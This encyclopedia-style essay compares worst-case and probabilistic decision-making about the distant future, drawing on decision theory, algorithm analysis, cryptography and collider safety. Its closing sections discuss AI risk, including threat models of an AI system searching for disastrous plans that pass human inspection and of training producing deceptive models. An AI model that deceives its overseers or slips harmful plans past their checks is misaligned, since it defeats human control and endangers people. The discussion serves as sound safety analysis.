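# Worst-case reasoning and probabilistic prediction about the long-run future

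## Two ways to reason about an unknown future

Worst-case reasoning and probabilistic prediction are two ways to make decisions when nobody can confidently foresee the results. Someone who reasons probabilistically lists the ways the future might go, assigns each a probability, and picks the option with the best average result. Someone who reasons from the worst case writes down assumptions about what can happen and looks for an option with a tolerable result in every case those assumptions allow. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists use both. The choice between them matters most for the distant future, where past records help least.

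A hypothetical decision shows the difference. A society has developed a powerful technology and can release it now, release it in stages with safeguards, or abandon it. The technology is either harmless or dangerous, and nobody can find out which before choosing. The table gives the value of each result on a common scale, with abandonment at zero.

| | Technology is harmless | Technology is dangerous |
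|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −300 |
| Release in stages with safeguards | 70 | −60 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 |

Releasing in stages loses the society 30 points if the technology is harmless and saves it 240 if the technology is dangerous. A forecaster who looks at this table asks how likely the dangerous state is, while a worst-case reasoner asks what the society can guarantee its members whether or not the technology is dangerous. They may well make different recommendations from the same six numbers.

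### The parts of a decision

Decision theorists call the rows of such a table acts, the columns states and the entries outcomes. A state is one way the world might be, complete in every respect that matters to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes states as things outside the decision-maker's control that influence the outcome. Thoma's *Decision Theory* adds the usual requirement that states be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one holds. Because the decision-maker can't control the state, "dangerous" must describe the technology as it is before anyone chooses. If a staged release could itself make the technology dangerous, say by giving criminals time to study it, the analyst would need a separate probability of danger for each act.

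A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. On the standard view, a person's credences over a complete list of mutually exclusive states add up to 1, so someone with a credence of 0.2 that the technology is dangerous has a credence of 0.8 that it is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses "prior" to mean the credences a person holds before taking new evidence into account.

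Priors can matter a great deal when evidence is thin. Suppose that a harmless technology would pass a certain safety trial nine times in ten, that a dangerous one would pass half the time, and that this one passes. A person whose prior for danger was 0.2 multiplies 0.2 by 0.5 to get 0.10 for "dangerous and passes", and 0.8 by 0.9 to get 0.72 for "harmless and passes". Since the trial did not fail, only these two possibilities remain, and the probability of danger is now 0.10 / 0.82, or about 0.12. A second person who began at 0.5 ends at 0.25 / 0.70, or about 0.36. Both applied the same rule to the same trial, yet the second person's probability of danger is still nearly three times the first's. A long run of trials would usually bring their estimates together, but one is rarely available for decisions about the far future.

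Expected utility combines credences with values. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an act is the utility of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability, added up:

EU(act) = p(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + p(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who assigns rain a probability of 0.6. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. Suppose the values are instead 4 for taking the umbrella, 2 for leaving it in rain and 8 for leaving it in sunshine. The order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home.

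The ranking of the outcomes did not change, only the gaps between them. A forecaster who wants to use the release table therefore needs more than agreement that −300 is worse than −60. People also have to agree on how much worse, relative to everything else in the table. (Multiplying every entry by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference to the advice.)

The release table also leaves out a lot, since it groups a great many possible futures into two columns. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 theory made this format standard, distinguished "grand world" problems, which specify everything that might be relevant to the choice, from the smaller ones that people can handle. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce: using a small table is rational to the extent that one has good reason to believe the full table would lead to the same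 answer. This test is easy to pass for a choice about next week's weather, but harder for one about the next century, because the missing details may be ones that nobody has thought of yet.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The vocabulary for this kind of ignorance goes back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. Fire insurance is an example. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which people do not know this, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that there are no similar instances to count.

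Knight conceded that when a person faces a single case on its own, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person expresses an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, then feels about it as they would about any other probability. This concession helps the forecaster, but it describes how people behave and leaves open whether the number deserves trust.

Sixteen years later John Maynard Keynes put the sceptical view more strongly. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article defending his book of almost the same name, he described roulette, life expectancy and even the weather as at most moderately uncertain. He contrasted these with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the social position of private wealth-owners in 1970. About such matters, he wrote, "there is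 no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever."

People have to act anyway, and Keynes described how they do it. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience justifies. They assume that current prices and opinion correctly sum up future prospects. And they copy the majority, because others may be better informed. Views with such a flimsy basis can change suddenly and violently. If he was right, agreement among forecasters about the distant future is weak evidence, because they may have copied one another's numbers.

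His list mixes harder cases with easier ones. An informed observer in 1937 had some reason to think a European war was more likely than it had been ten years before, even without any way to calculate how likely. Much of the argument between forecasters and their critics is about whether a comparison like that can justify a numerical probability.

"Deep uncertainty" is a more modern and broader term than Knight's "uncertainty", which concerned only probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page from the American policy research organization RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the model of how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* describes the second of these as disagreement over the prior probability distribution.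 In the release table, only the probability is unknown, because the two columns and six payoffs are fixed. In a real society, people would also disagree about whether staged safeguards work as well as the table assumes and whether −300 is close to the right figure for the harm.

Terminology varies between fields. Thoma notes that some decision theorists say "uncertainty" when a person can form a subjective probability and "ignorance" when the person cannot. This is nearly the reverse of Knight's usage. Economists often call Knight's uncertainty "ambiguity".

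In one study of climate policy, the method of reasoning affected the advice. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the costs of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. They had no agreed way to tell which version was right. They judged the most robust policy to be the one with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short, in a given model, of the best policy for that model. This policy reached full decarbonization in 2050. The policy that maximized expected welfare, with each version given equal probability, reached it nearly thirty years later.

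At least some of the thirty-year gap must come from something in the set-up other than worst-case thinking, perhaps the list of candidate policies or the way Rennels and colleagues scaled regret. They picked the 2050 policy from a list of 100 candidates and computed the averaging policy separately. When they ranked the candidates by average regret, which gives the worst case no special weight, the winner also decarbonized in 2050.

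RAND blames the older approach, which it calls "predict-then-act", for overconfidence among experts and distrust among the public. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, likewise argues that advice built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. RAND promotes the rival methods, so it has a stake in the question. The criticism is much stronger against a planner who picks one best-estimate future and optimizes for it, because that planner ignores the uncertainty. A forecaster who gives 30% to danger and 70% to harmlessness does account for uncertainty, so a critic would have to argue instead that the 30% has no basis.

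### What sets the long-run future apart

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy analysis, begins by conceding that a sophisticated reader should be very sceptical of attempts to answer questions about the long-term future. All forecasting is difficult, but questions about the far future pose several difficulties that questions about next month's sales mostly don't.

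The long-run future allows only one trial. Knight pointed out that a business can remove much of its uncertainty by pooling many cases, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. A society that releases a technology to the whole world has no other cases to pool. Part of the traditional argument for expected utility is that it gives good results over many choices, and that argument is weaker when the choice comes once and its stakes are far larger than any others. Knight thought that a sensible person hardly ever treats a case as wholly isolated, since life brings other gambles of similar size, except when a decision risks one's entire fortune or one's life. But he also held that odds somebody really knows are as good for a single bet as for a hundred. He thought the main problem with a unique event is that people lack the evidence to work out the odds.

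Feedback on claims about the long-run future comes late or never. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether rain followed about 70% of the time. Statisticians call a forecaster who passes this check calibrated. Someone who gives a 70% chance to some state of affairs in 2100 will probably not live to check it, and neither will anyone who relied on the number. Worst-case reasoners have the same difficulty, because their guarantees depend on assumptions about what can happen, and there are few early ways to test those assumptions for the far future.

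There is also no agreed list of states. Credences must add up to 1 over some list, and for the year 2100 the list is a guess. After describing the ways people differ in foresight, Knight added a further factor for events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. A worst-case guarantee doesn't protect against such events either, because it covers only the states on the list. If the release table had a third column, for a state in which the abandoned technology would have prevented some later disaster, the bottom row would contain a large negative number as well as the zeros that make it look safe.

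The last difference is that people, unlike the weather, can react to a forecast. A government that believes a warning about a dangerous technology may regulate it, and if the regulation prevents the harm, the warning will look mistaken. Commercial forecasts face a milder version of this problem. Most studies that projected passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel left out how ferry operators would change their prices and what low-cost airlines would do. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried less traffic than planners had predicted. Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* lists constant change of this sort as a source of deep uncertainty, along with the intrinsic limits to predictability in complex systems.

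### Three meanings of "worst case"

People use "worst case" to mean at least three different things, and arguments about the long-run future go wrong when people switch from one meaning to another.

In computer science and statistics, the worst case is the least favourable state that the stated assumptions allow. The worst-case reasoner in the release decision uses the phrase this way. If the two columns cover every possibility and the payoffs are right, the worst case for immediate release is −300, however likely or unlikely that outcome is. Similarly, an engineer can check a bridge against the heaviest lorry the law permits without predicting that one will cross it. The worst case depends on the assumptions, so a guarantee based on it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

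"Worst case" can also be a prediction. A person who says "assume the worst" may simply mean that the dangerous state is very probable, and one should ask for evidence, as with any other forecast. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on efforts to make AI systems behave as people intend, observes that writers on AI safety often propose assuming that something goes as badly as possible. The essay says that there are several distinct reasons for making this assumption, and that people make mistaken arguments because they conflate them.

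The remaining use is moral. Some people think preventing the worst outcomes, above all vast suffering, should take priority over securing good ones. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses the phrase for technical work on "s-risks", meaning risks of astronomical suffering, and says that choosing between this work and the broader effort to align AI with human values is mainly a normative question. Someone with this outlook might replace the −300 in the release table with a far larger negative number and then calculate expected utility as usual. The essay also reasons partly from likelihoods, arguing for instance that economic pressure will probably draw many people into alignment work, while precautions against vast suffering are unlikely ever to attract the same commercial interest.

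## What a worst-case guarantee promises

Computer scientists have made the most systematic use of worst-case reasoning. For them, a state is usually an input to a program, such as a list of names to sort, and the result is the number of steps the program takes. A program's worst-case running time for inputs of size n is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that size. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, calls using this maximum a modelling choice. Almost any two programs are each faster than the other on some inputs, so anyone who wants to rank them has to summarize each program's running times as a single number, and the maximum is one option.

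Quicksort is a standard way to sort a list. The program picks one item as the "pivot", moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and then repeats this on each side. If it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, every pivot is the smallest item left, so each round puts only one item in its final place. For a list of n items, the comparisons add up to (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1, or about n²/2. A million items would take about 500 billion comparisons.

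If the program picks each pivot at random, it makes at most about 2n ln n comparisons on average, which is less than 28 million for a million items. It compares the two items that belong in places i and j of the finished list, with i < j, only if one of them becomes a pivot before any item that belongs between them. The stretch from i to j holds j − i + 1 items, each equally likely to become a pivot first, so the chance of a comparison is 2/(j − i + 1). Adding these chances over all pairs gives the 2n ln n bound.

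This is an average over the program's own random choices, and it holds for every list. An unlucky run can still be slow, but no list makes a slow run likely. The guarantee needs one assumption about the outside world, which is that nobody who supplies the lists can predict the random choices.

### The appeal of a guarantee

The alternative is to average over inputs, which requires a probability for each input. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, points out that the inputs people meet in practice often follow distributions that are difficult to characterize. Whoever writes the default sorting routine for a programming language has little idea what people will sort with it. If the routine has a good worst-case guarantee, Roughgarden notes, its users don't have to know either. (The two kinds of average are related, through a theorem known as Yao's principle.)

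A worst-case guarantee also holds when an adversary chooses the input. If a website sorts its visitors' lists with a quicksort that always takes the first item as the pivot, a malicious visitor can tie it up by sending long lists that are already in order, even if it sorts ordinary visitors' lists quickly on average.

Worst-case guarantees can be combined, which is their least obvious advantage. If one program always finishes within n² steps, and a second always finishes within the square of the first one's time, the two together take at most n² + n⁴ steps. Averages don't reliably combine this way. Impagliazzo describes a program that takes n steps on nearly all inputs and 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 1/2ⁿ of them. Its average is about n + 1. If a follow-up task takes the square of that time, its average is about n² + 2ⁿ. With n = 30, the first average is 31 steps and the second is over a billion,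 because the rare slow inputs add only about one step to the first average but make up nearly all of the second.

He gives another reason, from chip design. A program that quickly checks most circuits may still fail on the smallest ones that can do a given job, which are the ones a designer trying to minimize size needs to check. Long-term plans have a similar problem. Each decision creates the situation in which people make the next one, and a method that does well in typical situations may do badly in the unusual ones to which earlier choices have led.

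### Codes and the problems behind them

Cryptographers explicitly state the assumptions their guarantees depend on. Perfect secrecy against an attacker with unlimited computing power requires a secret key at least as long as the messages, which is rarely practical. So cryptographers assume that the attacker has limited computing power and that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve within that limit, and prove that anyone who could break the code could also solve the problem.

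In an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the owner of the key publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes. People encrypt a message, written as a number, by squaring it and sending the remainder on division by N. Anyone who can read the messages can also factor N, and the proof is short. Suppose an attacker has a program that recovers square roots from such remainders, and let N be 77. The attacker picks a number, say 9, squares it to get 81, and gives the program the remainder, 4. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 4 (2, 9, 68 and 75), and the program's answer can't depend on which one the attacker picked. If it returns 2, the attacker subtracts 2 from 9 to get 7, which is a factor of 77. Half of the possible answers reveal the factors in this way, so a few tries are enough.

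This guarantee covers every method of reading the messages, including those nobody has thought of yet, provided that factoring N is too hard for the attacker. It also assumes that the attacker only listens. An attacker who can trick the owner into decrypting chosen messages can use the owner in place of the root-finding program and follow the steps of the proof to factor N.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Impagliazzo wrote in 1995 that people were confident it was hard because nobody had found a good method after some twenty years of intense research, and he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Peter Shor had recently shown that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later ran a competition to find replacements for existing public-key systems that would withstand both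 ordinary and quantum computers.

SIKE, one of the entrants, was built on SIDH, a 2011 method of exchanging keys. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden map, or "isogeny", between two elliptic curves. Castryck and Decru (2023) report in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that the best general attacks on an ordinary computer had taken a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of the prime that defines the system. For the smallest version of SIKE in the competition, that is on the order of 10³² steps.

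NIST advanced SIKE to its fourth round on 5 July 2022. Later that month, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH (Preliminary Version)*, broke that smallest version in about 62 minutes on a single core of an ordinary processor. They later cut this to about ten minutes. The largest version took less than 21 hours. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before anybody proposed SIDH. In an overview from 1 August, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, Sutherland (2022) stressed that the attack was not merely theoretical and promised to demonstrate it by solving a $50,000 challenge from Microsoft in under five minutes.

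The assumption that failed was narrow. Onuki (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, a Japanese talk on the attack, separates two problems. One is to find a map between two given curves, and the attack does not affect that problem. The other is to find the map when also told where it sends certain points. The two parties in SIDH publish this information because they need it to complete the exchange, and Castryck and Decru's method exploits it. A reader who had checked only that "finding isogenies is hard" would not have checked the claim that SIKE's users depended on.

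SIKE was one of many entries that were broken. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) reports that the competition's entries rested on many alternative mathematical assumptions, some of which collapsed under scrutiny. Bernstein (2023) counted 69 submissions in the first round and found that 48% had been broken by November 2023. The figure was 25% among those that got through the first round unbroken and 36% among those that NIST picked. He counted a submission as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher, so a submission could count as broken without having collapsed. The schemes were also mostly young, whereas factoring has a much longer record. Still, the figures give some idea of how often expert assumptions fail when other experts have a strong incentive to attack them.

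### The chance that the assumptions are false

A flawless proof would not have protected anyone who relied on SIKE, because the proof only covered the case in which the assumption held. Write F for "the guarantee fails" and A for "the assumptions are true". Then

P(F) = P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A).

Neither P(A) nor P(F | not A) can exceed 1, so

P(F) ≤ P(F | A) + P(not A).

The probability of failure is at most the failure rate under the assumptions plus the probability that the assumptions are false. If the failure rate is one in a billion and the assumptions have a 1% chance of being false, the probability of failure is at most about 1%. Improving the proof to bring the failure rate down to one in a trillion would still leave that limit at about 1%.

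This is awkward for anyone who turned to worst-case reasoning to avoid probabilities. The 1% is a credence, and there may be little evidence for it when the assumption concerns something new. A worst-case reasoner can decline to give a number, but still has to decide whether to rely on the guarantee.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply the same equation to scientific reports about catastrophes. They argue that when a report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion, that figure is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

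One in a thousand, as a guess for the chance that an argument is flawed, is at the low end of the evidence that Ord and colleagues cite. An analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved a model error. Its designers understood the relevant physics but left the decay of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For calculation errors, the best figures Ord and colleagues found came from hospitals, where 1–2% of administered drugs involve a dosing error even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

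Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people worried it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and one influential paper put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that paper's reasoning. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk the paper reported.

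The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The safety case treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the collisions are. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year. This was lower than the original risk, so finding a flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger.

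Much therefore depends on P(disaster | flawed argument), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster then has to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They think it is too bold to assume such a low number without a substantive argument. A physicist might answer that it isn't bold, because disaster would require several speculative hypotheses to be true together, and nobody had good reason to believe them before reading the safety report.

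Once SIKE's assumption failed, the scheme was almost certain to fail, because skilled people were looking for the weakness and would use it. A collider has no opponent looking for mistakes in its safety report. So the simple bound, though close to the truth when there is an opponent, may be far too high in cases like the collider's.

Ord and colleagues answer two further objections. The first is that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that, with no plausible mechanism for disaster, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the risks cancel. The second is that their own argument may be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is flawed and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that it is sound still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

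They advise using several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano has this structure. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes and the damage would be visible. If that reasoning also failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Cryptographers do the same when they combine an old scheme with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

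Even several arguments don't justify unlimited confidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Such a figure may follow correctly from the physics, but nobody could have grounds for thinking the chance of a mistake in the physics is nearly that small.

### When worst cases mislead

Relying on a worst-case guarantee can lead to a bad choice even when all its assumptions are true. The best-known example comes from linear programming, which means making a weighted sum as large as possible within limits on other weighted sums. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make. The permitted choices form a many-sided solid, and if there is a best choice, one can be found at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, from the 1940s, moves from corner to neighbouring corner,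 increasing the total until no further improvement is possible.

In practice, the number of moves the simplex method makes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and Roughgarden says the method routinely handles millions of variables. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems shaped like a slightly squashed cube, on which the method can visit every corner. A cube in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so a problem with 50 variables can take about 10¹⁵ moves. The ellipsoid method, the first with a good worst-case guarantee for linear programming, turned out to be much slower in practice. Anyone who went by worst cases alone would have switched to it and solved their problems more slowly, at least until later methods offered both the guarantee and the speed.

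Averages over random problems look much better for the simplex method, but real problems have a structure that random ones lack. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng's *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2004) combines the two approaches. An adversary chooses the problem, and then chance adds a small error to every number in it. The smoothed cost is the worst the adversary can achieve on average:

smoothed cost = maximum over inputs of (average number of steps on the input plus noise of size σ).

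As the noise level σ shrinks to zero, this measure becomes the worst case, and when σ is large enough to swamp the original numbers, it becomes the average case. Spielman and Teng showed that with small noise the simplex method needs only polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/σ. The usual interpretation is that the inputs that make the method slow depend on a precise arrangement of digits, which a little noise destroys.

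The original bound grew as the 86th power of the number of constraints, the 55th power of the number of variables and the 30th power of 1/σ. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced the dependence on noise to the square root of 1/σ and proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no version of the simplex method can do better. Halving the noise multiplies the old bound by about a billion and the new one by about 1.4.

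In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) admire the mathematics but doubt that it explains why the simplex method is fast. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, while random noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise changes only the non-zero entries, one common version of the method still takes exponentially long on Klee and Minty's example. The theory also seems to imply that less precise data should make the method faster, yet software manuals advise users to give as many digits as they can. In one well-known test problem, random changes of 0.1% to a constraint's coefficients make the original solution violate that constraint badly.

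"Beyond Smoothed Analysis: Analyzing the Simplex Method by the Book" proposes basing the analysis of an algorithm on observation. It draws its assumptions from textbooks, source code, manuals and interviews with developers, then uses them to prove that the simplex method runs in polynomial time on average. This was possible because people have been solving linear programs since the 1940s. Nobody has a comparable collection of past long-run futures to show which assumptions about them are realistic.

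Roughgarden calls the worst-case view of inputs the "Murphy's Law" model, in which someone picks the worst possible input for the chosen program. He finds it paranoid outside security applications. By that standard, worst-case reasoning about the long-run future makes most sense against opponents who will adapt, such as hostile governments or criminals. Pessimistic AI alignment researchers would add AI systems to that list. Worst-case reasoning makes less sense for earthquakes, because where they strike doesn't depend on how well a city has prepared.

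### Five worlds without probabilities

Computer scientists also reason about several possible sets of assumptions at once. The central open question of their field is whether P = NP, which means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check (the class NP) is also easy to solve. Most experts think this is false, but nobody has proved it either way. Impagliazzo described five worlds consistent with what people knew, and worked out what life would be like in each.

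| World | What is true there | What code-makers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Almost nothing, since anyone can break any code |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding one is itself hard | Almost nothing |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to find, but nobody can make one and know its answer | Almost nothing |
| Minicrypt | People can make hard problems with known answers, but strangers cannot agree on a secret in public | Sign messages, and talk privately if they shared a key beforehand |
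| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel | Almost anything, including secure electronic voting |

He illustrated them with a story about the young Gauss, whose schoolteacher wants to humiliate him with a problem that the teacher can solve and Gauss can't. In Pessiland, the teacher can find problems that Gauss can't solve, but he can't solve them either. He can succeed only in Minicrypt and Cryptomania.

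Impagliazzo described what researchers would have to prove to show which world they live in. A fast method for just one of the hardest problems in NP would establish Algorithmica. To establish Minicrypt, they would have to break every possible way of agreeing on a secret in public, and he saw no clear way to begin. He thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, as far as anyone knew, but he gave no probabilities.

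This kind of analysis can guide decisions without any numbers. Agreeing on secrets in public requires the ability to make hard problems with known answers, which requires P ≠ NP. A claim can never be more probable than something it implies. So an engineer who needs only digital signatures, which work in both Minicrypt and Cryptomania, can assume just that hard problems with known answers exist. That assumption is at least as likely to be true as everything Cryptomania requires. But this ordering doesn't show whether the risk is 1% or 40%, and it doesn't help an engineer who needs to agree on secrets in public.

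In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak (2023) borrowed the format for a much less mathematical question, the future of AI. In AI-Fizzle, progress in AI soon stalls. In Futurama, AI matters about as much as the industrial revolution and does more good than harm. In AI-Dystopia, similar technology brings mass surveillance, job losses and entrenched inequality. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI systems become something like an alien civilization, which is benevolent in the first and fatal to humanity in the second. They declined to assign probabilities to these worlds, hoping that explicit assumptions would help ground the debate about risk.

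They also conceded that the analogy is imperfect. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so one of them has always been the real one, though people don't know which. The AI worlds depend on discoveries, laws and social choices as well as mathematics. Humanity could end up in a mixture of them, in none, or in one after another, and people might disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. The worlds therefore can't serve as the states in a decision table.

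Aaronson and Barak don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, which causes trouble when they turn to policy. They say regulation hardly matters in AI-Fizzle and is probably superfluous in Singularia. In Futurama, it should prevent concentrations of power and put AI through something like drug trials. In Paperclipalypse, anything short of a militarily enforced worldwide ban might be futile. Since these recommendations conflict, they acknowledge that the practical effect of regulation depends largely on which scenarios people consider most likely. They also suggest concentrating on the other scenarios, however likely Paperclipalypse is, because ordinary regulation could do so little in that one. This sets the worst outcome aside, which is nearly the opposite of worst-case reasoning.

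Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, objected to the essay's stated assumptions in the comments. He wrote that Paperclipalypse doesn't require an AI with one strange, specific goal, because a system with a thousand desires would be just as dangerous if satisfying some of them used up all the available resources. Barak replied that the essay had presented the single goal only as the standard depiction, and that he saw no reason why AI systems wouldn't want to conserve other species, as many humans do.

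Aaronson explained his reluctance to forecast in a 2023 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk. He said that after 25 years in quantum computing, he couldn't predict very well what people would discover in that small field in the next few years, let alone what AI would do to civilization over a century. In his view, scientists have made progress by looking a short distance ahead and taking the next step. To do that, they need a clear mathematical theory or data, because either can supply "something external to yourself that can tell you when you were wrong". He thought AI safety had lacked both for decades and had only recently acquired data, from systems such as GPT.

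He does make some predictions. He told Filan that he occasionally accepts bets, and he expected language models to become much more integrated with web browsing within a year. He also wanted people to list warning signs in advance and decide how they would respond to each, which doesn't require assigning probabilities.

But a plan to respond to warnings works only if the warnings come in time. Aaronson relied on a forecast that they would, because he expected AI systems to become capable of deception gradually, with clumsy attempts appearing well before dangerous ones. His evidence was that other skills had developed gradually. Earlier versions of GPT struggled with basic mathematics, while later ones could manage high-school word problems. That is weaker evidence about deception than about arithmetic, because a system that had become good at deceiving people might not show it. Aaronson said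 that if the ability arrived all at once, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that humanity was doomed.

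## Assuming the worst in AI safety research

Many AI alignment researchers reason as though whatever could go wrong will. One researcher may assume that a future system will deceive its designers because she expects it to. Another may think deception is unlikely but assume it anyway because that gives him a cleaner problem to solve. Evidence that deception is rare would count against her prediction, but he could accept that evidence and keep making the assumption.

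Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, collected six reasons for assuming the worst in his 2021 essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Mary Phuong, who discussed the essay with him, proposed sorting them by two questions: when people should believe that things will go badly, and when they should concentrate on the cases in which things do.

### Reasons to expect things to go badly

Expecting the worst makes most sense when something is optimizing against you. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking the plans of an AI system that wants to harm them. Even if very few of its possible plans are both disastrous and innocent-looking, the system will look for those few. A critic who finds the danger far-fetched has to show that nothing is selecting for bad plans, that no disastrous plan looks innocent, or that such plans are too hard for the system to find.

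The reasoning is different if most of the possibilities happen to be bad. Training an AI system is in effect an automatic search through a vast number of possible models for one that scores well. Shlegeris cites an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that this search can reach a deceptive model in more ways than a reliably well-behaved one. But the search doesn't select for harm, so if half of the models it might find were safe, Shlegeris says, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving. To rebut the argument about deceptive models, a critic has to offer a better estimate of the proportions.

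Suppose a million plans would pass inspection and ten of them are disastrous. A process that picks at random has a one in 100,000 chance of picking a disastrous one, and removing nine of the ten cuts this to about one in a million. An adversary who can search the whole list will find a disastrous plan either way.

Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often confuse these two situations, and says he caught himself doing it shortly before he wrote the essay. Both can arise with the same AI system, at different stages:

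P(disaster) = P(training produces a dangerous model) × P(the model finds a gap in the safeguards, given that it is dangerous).

Making dangerous models ten times rarer cuts the risk tenfold, but closing nine out of ten gaps in the safeguards may barely reduce it, because a capable adversary can exploit the one that remains.

Counting possibilities can mislead too. In the comments on Paul Christiano's 2021 essay *My research methodology*, one reader observed that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet you could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Those bets would win because engineers don't choose designs at random. Another commenter replied that the comparison depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for advanced AI.

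Shlegeris also considers projects that would fail if any one of many unlikely problems occurred. He doesn't expect a terrorist to join the workers who label an AI system's training data and then sabotage it. But he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible as that one. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. At 0.01% each, it would be only about 1%. A critic can therefore dispute the size of the individual risks, or deny that a single failure would ruin the outcome.

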